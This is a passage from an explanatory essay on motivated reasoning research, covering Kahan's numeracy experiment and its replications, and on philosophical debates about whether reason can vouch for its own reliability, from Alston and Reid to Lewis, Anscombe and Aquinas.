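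In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article that said caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing to fear, coffee drinking made no such difference. This makes it less likely that the women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced simply because they knew more about it.

Much of the later research is about politics. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, and found that people judge the same information more favourably when it suits their political side. The average correlation was about 0.25, and liberals and conservatives were nearly equally biased. *How People Reason About Stare Decisis* (2026) notes in its review of this research that people also spend longer reading political arguments they disagree with. Presumably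 they are looking for flaws.

Mercier and Sperber explain motivated reasoning as preparation for an argument. People who expect to have to defend an opinion collect reasons for it in advance. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on an online forum, objects that people also do this where it can't help them socially, such as when they invent excuses although an apology would obviously earn them more credit. The objection isn't decisive, since a habit that evolved because it usually helped could still occur where it doesn't help. But it does suggest that some motivated reasoning serves to protect people's feelings rather than to prepare them for an argument.

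### Skin cream and gun control

The most discussed experiment on the subject made a more alarming claim, that people who are good with numbers are especially prone to political bias. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. Some of them read that it was a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

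| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

(The participants didn't see the last column.) They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The right answer is that the cream makes things worse, because a larger share of people got better without it. It looks effective because far more of its users got better than got worse. According to *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, a common mistake is to compare only the two numbers in the first column.

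Other participants saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows showed cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. In each version, the researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked and sometimes that it didn't.

The problem was hard, and 59 per cent of answers were wrong. When it was about a skin cream, people who scored higher on a separate test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better, and politics made no difference. When it was about a gun ban, people were more likely to get the right answer if it suited their politics. This gap was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 among people with high numeracy.

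Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people looked closely at the figures only when the obvious answer was unwelcome. If the ban seemed at first glance to have failed, a numerate Democrat would check the figures and find that it had worked. If it seemed to have worked, she would stop there and get the answer wrong. They add that this can make sense for the individual, because her opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime but may greatly affect whether her friends still like her.

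### The replications

The evidence that numerate people are more biased was never very strong. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. If numerate people are more biased, education might make political disagreements worse.

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 people and five topics, including gun control, health care and immigration. Kahan had argued that earlier attempts to repeat it failed because their samples were unrepresentative, so the team first confirmed with one of the original researchers that its sample was good enough.

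The political gap was 9.3 percentage points, but it was no larger among numerate people, who were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the gap was smaller among the more numerate half (about 2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), although this difference could easily be due to chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues list ten other independent attempts to replicate Kahan's result. One succeeded, with an Australian sample, six failed and three had mixed results. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) was one of the failures, and Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) published a guest post that examined whether it was a convincing replication. When Ballarini and Sloman asked people to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, numerate participants were more likely than others to choose a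 correct answer that went against their beliefs. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) similarly found that numerate people were better at telling apart two invented studies with opposite results, although the results were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how strongly people's attitudes influenced them.

People's politics therefore probably affect how they read a table of figures, but less than Kahan reported, and skill with numbers doesn't seem to increase the effect.

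### The same pattern without a motive

Even the smaller gap might not be due to desire. A shopper who gets a £400 bill for two loaves of bread will check it, though she wouldn't check a bill for £4. She isn't biased, because surprising results are more likely to be mistakes. In the same way, a Republican who expects gun bans to fail may check a table that seems to show one working, even if he would like to be wrong.

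Beliefs can also affect which sources people trust. Suppose two people both think that there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain researcher is competent. A competent researcher always gets the right answer, and an incompetent one might as well toss a coin. The researcher announces that a gun ban cut crime. By Bayes' theorem, someone who was already 90 per cent sure that it did should now think the researcher competent with probability

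(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64 per cent.

For someone who was 90 per cent sure that it didn't, the figure is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17 per cent.

They now disagree sharply about the quality of the same research, although neither has let a wish affect the calculation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments can't rule out this kind of disagreement. Researchers can randomly assign the result a person sees, but not her party, and Democrats and Republicans differ in what they expect as well as what they want.

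Kahan's own data contain a hint of this. Whatever their politics, people were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was that the gun ban had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants on both sides expected the ban to fail.

Stagnaro and colleagues asked people about their existing beliefs and adjusted for the answers, which reduced the political gap only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This is some evidence of motivated reasoning, but a few questions can't capture everything a person believes about gun control, so existing beliefs could still explain part of the remaining gap.

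A cleverer design makes people's expectations irrelevant. Economists asked people to estimate figures on subjects such as crime and immigration, choosing a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Each person then got either a message that the true figure was higher or a message that it was lower, and judged whether the source was reliable. Since both messages were equally likely to that person, neither should have changed her opinion of the source. (In the formula above, 0.9 becomes 0.5, and the answer is 50 per cent.) But people trusted the message more when it favoured their political side. This is the best evidence that wishes themselves distort political judgment.

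It doesn't show how often they do. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that rational and motivated learning often look alike. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still treat the role of prior beliefs as an open question. Many people who seem to be fooling themselves may just have started from different information.

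### Whether character predicts accuracy

If vice impairs reason, people with stronger vices should hold more false beliefs. To test this, Marco Meyer, Mark Alfano and Boudewijn de Bruin developed the Epistemic Vice Scale, a short questionnaire that measures indifference to the truth and rigidity in one's beliefs. Its definition of vice is much like Cassam's. In a survey of 998 Americans, published in 2021, people with high scores believed more misinformation about Covid-19. The scale predicted this better than education, political identity or a test of reflective thinking did.

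The scale relies on people's descriptions of themselves, and rigid people may not think of themselves as rigid. The survey also can't show whether the traits or the conspiracy beliefs came first. Someone who picks up a conspiracy theory from friends might then become less interested in what experts say.

Psychologists measure "actively open-minded thinking" with questionnaires that ask people whether they agree, for instance, that one should take account of evidence against one's beliefs. Forecasting is a good test of whether people who think this way are more accurate, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. The more accurate forecasters tended to be more open-minded, but also more intelligent and better informed about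 politics. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy much better than how open-minded they said they were, so what they did seems to have mattered more.

Mercier and Sperber cite work by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who found that people favour their own side more or less regardless of intelligence or open-mindedness. Earlier studies had often mixed up the ability to tell true claims from false ones with the tendency to accept claims that suit one's side. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) separated the two. It found that more reflective and open-minded people were better at telling true claims from false ones, but that neither trait was reliably related to how readily people accepted claims that suited their side.

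The numeracy experiments support the same conclusion, since the numerate people in Stagnaro's study were more accurate but no less partisan. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and his colleagues likewise found that more analytic people came closer to revising their political beliefs as Bayes' theorem requires, with little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias.

*Pro‐Science Beliefs* (2025) describes some surveys in which the most reflective liberals and conservatives disagree most about climate change. But people who think more about a subject may also read more about it, and liberals and conservatives tend to read different things. On the whole, intelligence seems to make people more accurate but not more impartial, so a clever person has no good reason to assume that she is fairer than her opponents.

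### Desire and triangles

Aristotle thought that pleasure and pain corrupt judgments about what to do but not judgments about triangles. The skin-cream experiment partly supports this, since people's politics did not affect their arithmetic when the numbers were about a rash. But politics did affect it when the same numbers were about gun control. Aristotle could reply that whether to ban handguns is a practical question, but the participants only had to say what the table showed, which was a matter of arithmetic in both versions. The results fit better with the idea that desire interferes with reasoning on any subject where someone has something to lose.

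Having something at stake can also improve people's judgment. In a 1979 study that Mercier and Sperber describe, students heard arguments for a new compulsory exam. Those who would have to take it were much more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones. They presumably didn't want another exam, but the prospect of taking it gave them a reason to pay attention.

Most of the errors in these experiments have little to do with desire. People who wrongly choose the 4 card, for example, have no reason to want it to be right. In the skin-cream problem, even among people in the top half for numeracy, fewer than half found the right answer. Aquinas's account of vice does little to explain mistakes like these, though they wouldn't have surprised him, since he thought that people need teachers to reach the truth.

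None of the traits measured in these studies is a vice that Aquinas blamed for dullness of mind, such as gluttony or lust. Indifference to the truth comes closest to his description of people who turn away from what they could know. To test his claim, a psychologist would have to compare gluttons with temperate people of similar talent and education. Besides counting mistakes, the psychologist would have to find out how often the gluttons put their minds to reasoning, because Aquinas allowed that a glutton could reason subtly when he did.

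## Whether reason can vouch for its own reliability

The psychologists who found that people reason badly had to use reasoning to calculate percentages and decide which explanation the results supported. If human reasoning were thoroughly unreliable, nobody should trust those steps. Anyone who concludes from the same experiments that people reason fairly well also relies on reasoning to reach that conclusion.

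The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared trying to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

### Checking colour vision by looking again

Suppose a woman wonders whether her colour vision is reliable. She looks at a lemon and believes it is yellow. To check, she looks again, sees that it is yellow and marks her first belief correct. She does the same with 19 other objects, scores 20 out of 20 and concludes that her colour vision is excellent. A man who can't tell red from green could give himself the same test and get the same score.

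The American philosopher William Alston named this fault in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument is epistemically circular if it supports a faculty's reliability with beliefs that the faculty itself produced. An ordinary circular argument has its conclusion among its premises. The woman's premises are only about lemons and other objects, but she has no reason to accept them unless she already trusts her colour vision.

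Alston thought the problem affects perception as a whole. If someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, a friend can look too, or a camera can photograph the scene. But the friend has to use his eyes, and somebody has to look at the photograph. Pointing to successful predictions based on perception doesn't help, because people have to look to see whether the predictions came true. Alston thought memory and reasoning were probably in the same position. He later wrote that nobody can satisfactorily show that any of these basic sources of belief is reliable.

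### What a circular argument can do

Even so, Alston argued that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose people are justified in believing what they see unless they have a reason to doubt it. Then the woman can be justified in believing that the lemon is yellow before she has any view about her colour vision. If her vision is in fact good, her premises are true and justified, and they support her conclusion.

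One might object that she first needs a justified belief that her colour vision is reliable. Alston replied that this requirement would never end. If seeing the lemon isn't enough without a justified belief that seeing is reliable, then the two together shouldn't be enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable, and so on. At some point a person must be justified without having checked, and Alston saw no reason why that shouldn't be at the start.

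However, the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts the woman's colour vision, because they will doubt her premises for the same reason. Alston thought the argument could help only someone who already relies on her colour vision in practice and wonders whether there is any reason to.

It isn't much help even to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later book in which Alston admits that people could defend crystal balls in the same way. If a crystal ball were reliable, its owner could use it to confirm its past pronouncements. The method therefore doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust.

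Some philosophers think these arguments have a worse fault than failing to persuade. Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she notes the reading and, because she trusts the gauge, also notes that the tank is full. After many readings she concludes that the gauge is always right. Roxanne never doubted the gauge, so she didn't need persuading, but it is hard to believe that she has learned anything about its reliability.

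The simplest explanation is that Roxanne's test couldn't have come out any other way. She would have given a broken gauge a perfect score. The woman with the lemon has a slightly better test, because looking twice would expose colour vision that was wrong at random. Suppose she starts out 80 per cent confident that her colour vision is accurate. She gives a 10 per cent chance to the possibility that she sees one of ten colours at random each time, and 10 per cent to the possibility that she always confuses the same colours. If she saw colours at random, the chance that all 20 second looks would match the first would be 1 in 10²⁰, so she can dismiss that possibility. But if she always confused the same colours, she would be certain to pass. Her confidence that her vision is accurate should therefore rise only to

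0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89 per cent.

She still thinks accurate vision eight times as likely as systematic confusion, exactly as she did before the test.

One way to rule out Roxanne's reasoning is to require that people know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. But this rule leads to an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion. People need to know some truths to test whether a source is reliable, but they can't know any truths without a source they already know to be reliable. Under this rule, nobody could know anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the puzzle has no completely satisfactory solution.

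### Reid's defence of the senses

Reid's usual opponent was a sceptic who trusted reason but wanted proof that the senses were reliable. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), which *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints, Reid asked why he should trust reason more than perception when they came "both out of the same shop". If the maker had given him one faulty faculty, he might have given him another. Magnus, in *Reid's Defense of Common Sense*, sets out the argument as a choice between three policies:

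- **Trust every faculty.** What people see then counts as evidence about the world unless they have some particular reason to doubt it.
- **Trust none.** People then have no reason to believe anything, but they have no reason to doubt anything either.
- **Trust some.** People then need a reason for their choice. The usual complaint about the senses is that they sometimes mislead us, but reasoning sometimes misleads us too.

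Magnus points out that this argument shows only that people who trust reason should also trust perception. He compares it to a proof that one set of mathematical axioms is consistent if another set is. The argument has no force against a sceptic who trusts neither reason nor perception.

The comparison with a shop also has a weakness, since a shop can sell good knives and bad umbrellas. Similarly, natural selection may have given people accurate eyesight but an inflated opinion of themselves. But anyone who makes this distinction used her faculties to get some evidence for it. Reid's argument is a good one against the people he objected to, who single out perception for doubt without any such evidence.

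Reid had three answers for someone who distrusted reason as well as the senses. One was that believing his senses had kept him alive long enough to learn the logic that sceptics use. This is another track-record argument, since Reid had to rely on his memory to know how well his senses had served him. Another was that if he managed to stop believing his senses, he would walk into posts and end up in a madhouse. That shows it is prudent to act on what one sees, which few sceptics would deny. He also said that he couldn't stop believing his senses if he tried, which resembles a more recent argument about reason.

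### Whether anyone can judge reason from outside

In *The last word*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1997) argues that people cannot step outside reasoning to judge it. Suppose someone says that people believe two and two make four only because believing it helped their ancestors survive. She has to reason from evidence to reach this conclusion, and her explanation of why the belief helped probably assumes that when two lions joined two others, there were four lions to avoid.

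In *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Fear of Religion*, a chapter of the same book, Nagel endorses an evolutionary explanation of reason from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick suggested that some truths seem obvious to people because ancestors who found them obvious did better. But Nagel thinks people also need an independent reason to trust their reasoning, and he seems to be right, because something can seem obvious and be useful without being quite true. Euclid's geometry seemed obvious for two thousand years, and it is accurate enough for measuring fields, but physicists have found that space doesn't exactly fit it.

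The British philosopher Simon Blackburn, in his *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*, agrees with part of this. His example is double-blind drug trials, in which neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug. The right reply to a relativist who calls these trials just the Western way of doing things is that nobody has a better way to test drugs. But Blackburn complains that Nagel treats such victories as support for a much grander claim, that human minds are in harmony with an order of reasons in the universe. Blackburn also sees no reason why a natural explanation of how people think must weaken the authority of their thinking. If he is right, an evolutionary explanation of reason may neither justify nor undermine trust in it.

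A sceptic can accept that people cannot do without reason and still ask whether it is reliable. A man who owns only one clock has to use it to tell the time, but that doesn't make it right. Magnus makes a similar point about Reid's first answer. If people cannot doubt that there is an external world, they have a good reason not to try, but this doesn't show that their belief is justified. People can also be wrong about what they are able to doubt, as were those who thought Euclid's axioms were beyond question.

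Alston defended trust in our basic faculties on practical grounds, though he later dropped the argument. He argued that people can't give up all their beliefs, and that if they replaced their settled ways of forming beliefs, they would have no better proof that the new ways were reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the sceptic never denied this, only that people have good grounds for thinking that the resulting beliefs are true. The sceptic's reply seems correct, but the lack of independent proof that reason is reliable doesn't show that it is unreliable.

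### Causes and grounds

C. S. Lewis, the British writer and Christian apologist, argued that naturalists have a reason to distrust their own thinking. In the first edition of *Miracles* (1947), he claimed that nobody should trust a belief if irrational causes fully explain it. For example, if a fever fully explains why a man believes there are snakes in his room, his belief is no evidence of snakes. Lewis thought naturalists had to say that irrational causes fully explain every belief, since on their view thoughts come from the movements of matter in the brain. Their belief in naturalism would then be no more trustworthy than the man's belief in the snakes.

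The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at an Oxford debating club in 1948. She objected that he had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Prejudice and wishful thinking are irrational causes, and people know from experience that they often lead to mistakes. Brain events are merely non-rational, and they can cause a belief without making it mistaken or unreasonable.

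Anscombe also distinguished the causes of a belief from its grounds. Suppose a student writes a proof in geometry. A physiologist might one day explain every movement of her pen, but we would still have to read the proof to know whether it is valid. Explaining how she came to write it doesn't rule out the reasons that support her conclusion.

Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition, where he now distinguished two meanings of "because". "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster" gives a cause, whereas "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground. Lewis argued that in good reasoning, seeing that the grounds support a belief must cause a person to hold it. If events in her brain already explain the belief, it is hard to see how the grounds could make any difference.

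This is a better argument, but a shop till suggests an answer. The currents in its circuits fully explain why it shows a total of £12. The till also shows £12 because the shopping comes to £12, and it would have shown £13 if there had been another £1 item. Both explanations can be correct because an engineer designed the circuits to follow the rules of arithmetic.

Lewis could reply that the engineer had a mind, and that on the naturalist's view nobody designed the brain. The dispute is then about whether natural selection could have made brains that respond to good grounds, which is close to Plantinga's question. Anscombe was right that physical causes don't by themselves discredit a belief, but her distinction doesn't explain how brains came to follow good reasons.

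### Whether the Thomist does better

On Stump's reading, Aquinas thought that human faculties are reliable because God designed them for knowing the truth. Di Ceglie (2018), in *On Aquinas's Theological Reliabilism*, accepts this reading but asks how anyone knows that such a God exists. Aquinas held that people can prove this by reason. Di Ceglie objects that if proof were the only way to know it, the view would be circular, since a person would trust her reason because God made it and believe in God because her reason had proved that he exists.

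In his introduction to Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense*, Derek Brookes reports that Reid made a similar objection to Descartes. Reid argued that anyone who tries to prove that a good creator exists has already trusted reasoning without proof, and might as well have trusted his other faculties too.

Di Ceglie's solution is that Aquinas's confidence in human faculties ultimately depended on faith. Aquinas thought that believers hold to their faith even more firmly than to a proof, because God moves their will to assent. If a philosopher's argument contradicts the faith, Aquinas held that it must contain a mistake, though people must still use reason to find it.

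This avoids the original circle, but it moves the problem to faith. A believer has to use her memory and judgment to understand what God has revealed, and to distinguish the faith God gave her from a conviction she would have picked up from her parents anyway. A follower of another religion may hold incompatible beliefs just as firmly. Di Ceglie grants that the view that faith should have the last word "is itself taken from faith".

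A Thomist can answer as Alston did. If God causes her faith, her beliefs may be knowledge even though she can't prove this to anyone who doubts it. But a naturalist can say the same. If natural selection gave her reliable faculties, she may know a great deal, including some biology, without first proving that they are reliable. The Thomist can add that her beliefs support each other, since a God who wanted people to have knowledge would give them good faculties. However, beliefs taken from a crystal ball would also support each other if one of them was that the ball is reliable. Thomists and naturalists are therefore equally placed to answer someone who doubts all human faculties.

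### Whether biology can vouch for reason

An evolutionary defence of human faculties might begin with the claim that people who often misjudged the edge of a cliff left few descendants. But biologists had to use perception, memory and reasoning to learn how natural selection works, since they looked at fossils and living animals, remembered what they saw and drew conclusions. The defence is therefore circular as an answer to someone who doubts all of these faculties, just as the lemon test was.

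Evolutionary attacks on reason face a similar difficulty. A post by the Evangelical Philosophical Society (2008) criticises the psychologist Steven Pinker for writing that "our brains were shaped for fitness, not for truth". If this meant that people can't trust anything their brains produce, they couldn't trust Pinker's theory either. But his remark could mean only that people are naturally better at some kinds of thinking than others, in which case they could still trust a theory that many scientists have tested.

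The evolutionary defence is better than Roxanne's test in one respect, because the research behind it can give unwelcome results. Scientists studying vision, for example, found that each human eye has a blind spot, which people don't normally notice, and that bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans can't. A method that can uncover faults in human faculties deserves more confidence than one that would give them a perfect score however unreliable they were. This will not reassure someone who doubts every faculty, because scientists relied on their eyes to discover the blind spot.

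### Total doubt and local doubt

People who doubt all their faculties usually have an argument for doing so. Suppose Plantinga's argument convinces a woman that she can't trust anything she thinks. If her conclusion is right, she has no reason to trust the steps that led her to it.

Some ancient sceptics accepted this result. They compared their arguments to a laxative, which leaves the body along with whatever it drives out. Similarly, Plantinga could say that he is only showing naturalists what follows from their own beliefs, and that any instability is their problem. This is a fair way to criticise a set of beliefs, but it doesn't give the woman a lasting reason to doubt her faculties, because she loses that reason once she stops trusting the argument. If she then trusts her reasoning again, the argument may convince her again.

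Doubt about a single faculty is different, because people can check that faculty against the others. In the 1790s, the English chemist John Dalton noticed that a geranium that looked blue to him in daylight looked red by candlelight. He asked his friends, and nearly all of them saw no change, but his brother saw the same one he did. Dalton concluded that he and his brother saw colours differently from most people. He could not have discovered this by looking at the geranium again in daylight. He relied on his hearing, his memory and other people's eyes, none of which he had reason to doubt.

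The woman with the lemon can do the same. She can write down the colours of 20 objects and compare her list with a friend's, or use an instrument that measures the light from each object and displays the result as a number. She needs her eyes to read the number, but she doesn't need to tell colours apart. If someone with systematically confused colour vision would have a one in ten chance of passing this test, and she passes, her confidence in her colour vision should rise from 89 per cent to about 99 per cent.

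People can check much of their reasoning in this way too. Someone who is unsure of her answer to the four-card puzzle can make the cards and turn them over, or ask a person who gave a different answer to explain it. She still has to think about what she finds, but she doesn't have to repeat the step she was unsure about. Such checks aren't available for the simplest rules of logic. For example, if all cards with vowels have even numbers, and a card has a vowel, then it must have an even number. It is hard to see how anyone could test that inference without relying on it or on something equally basic. Nagel's argument is strongest here, because a person who gave up such inferences could not even state what would count against them.

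A check helps much less if it is likely to repeat the error it is meant to catch. The Müller-Lyer illusion makes equal lines look unequal to nearly everyone, so asking a friend to compare them won't help, but measuring them with a ruler will. Some beliefs can't be checked by anything as independent as a ruler. If a man suspects that evolution gave him the feeling that strangers deserve less than his cousins do, he can ask other people whether they feel the same. But they may have the feeling for the same evolutionary reason, and then he would learn very little from their agreement.
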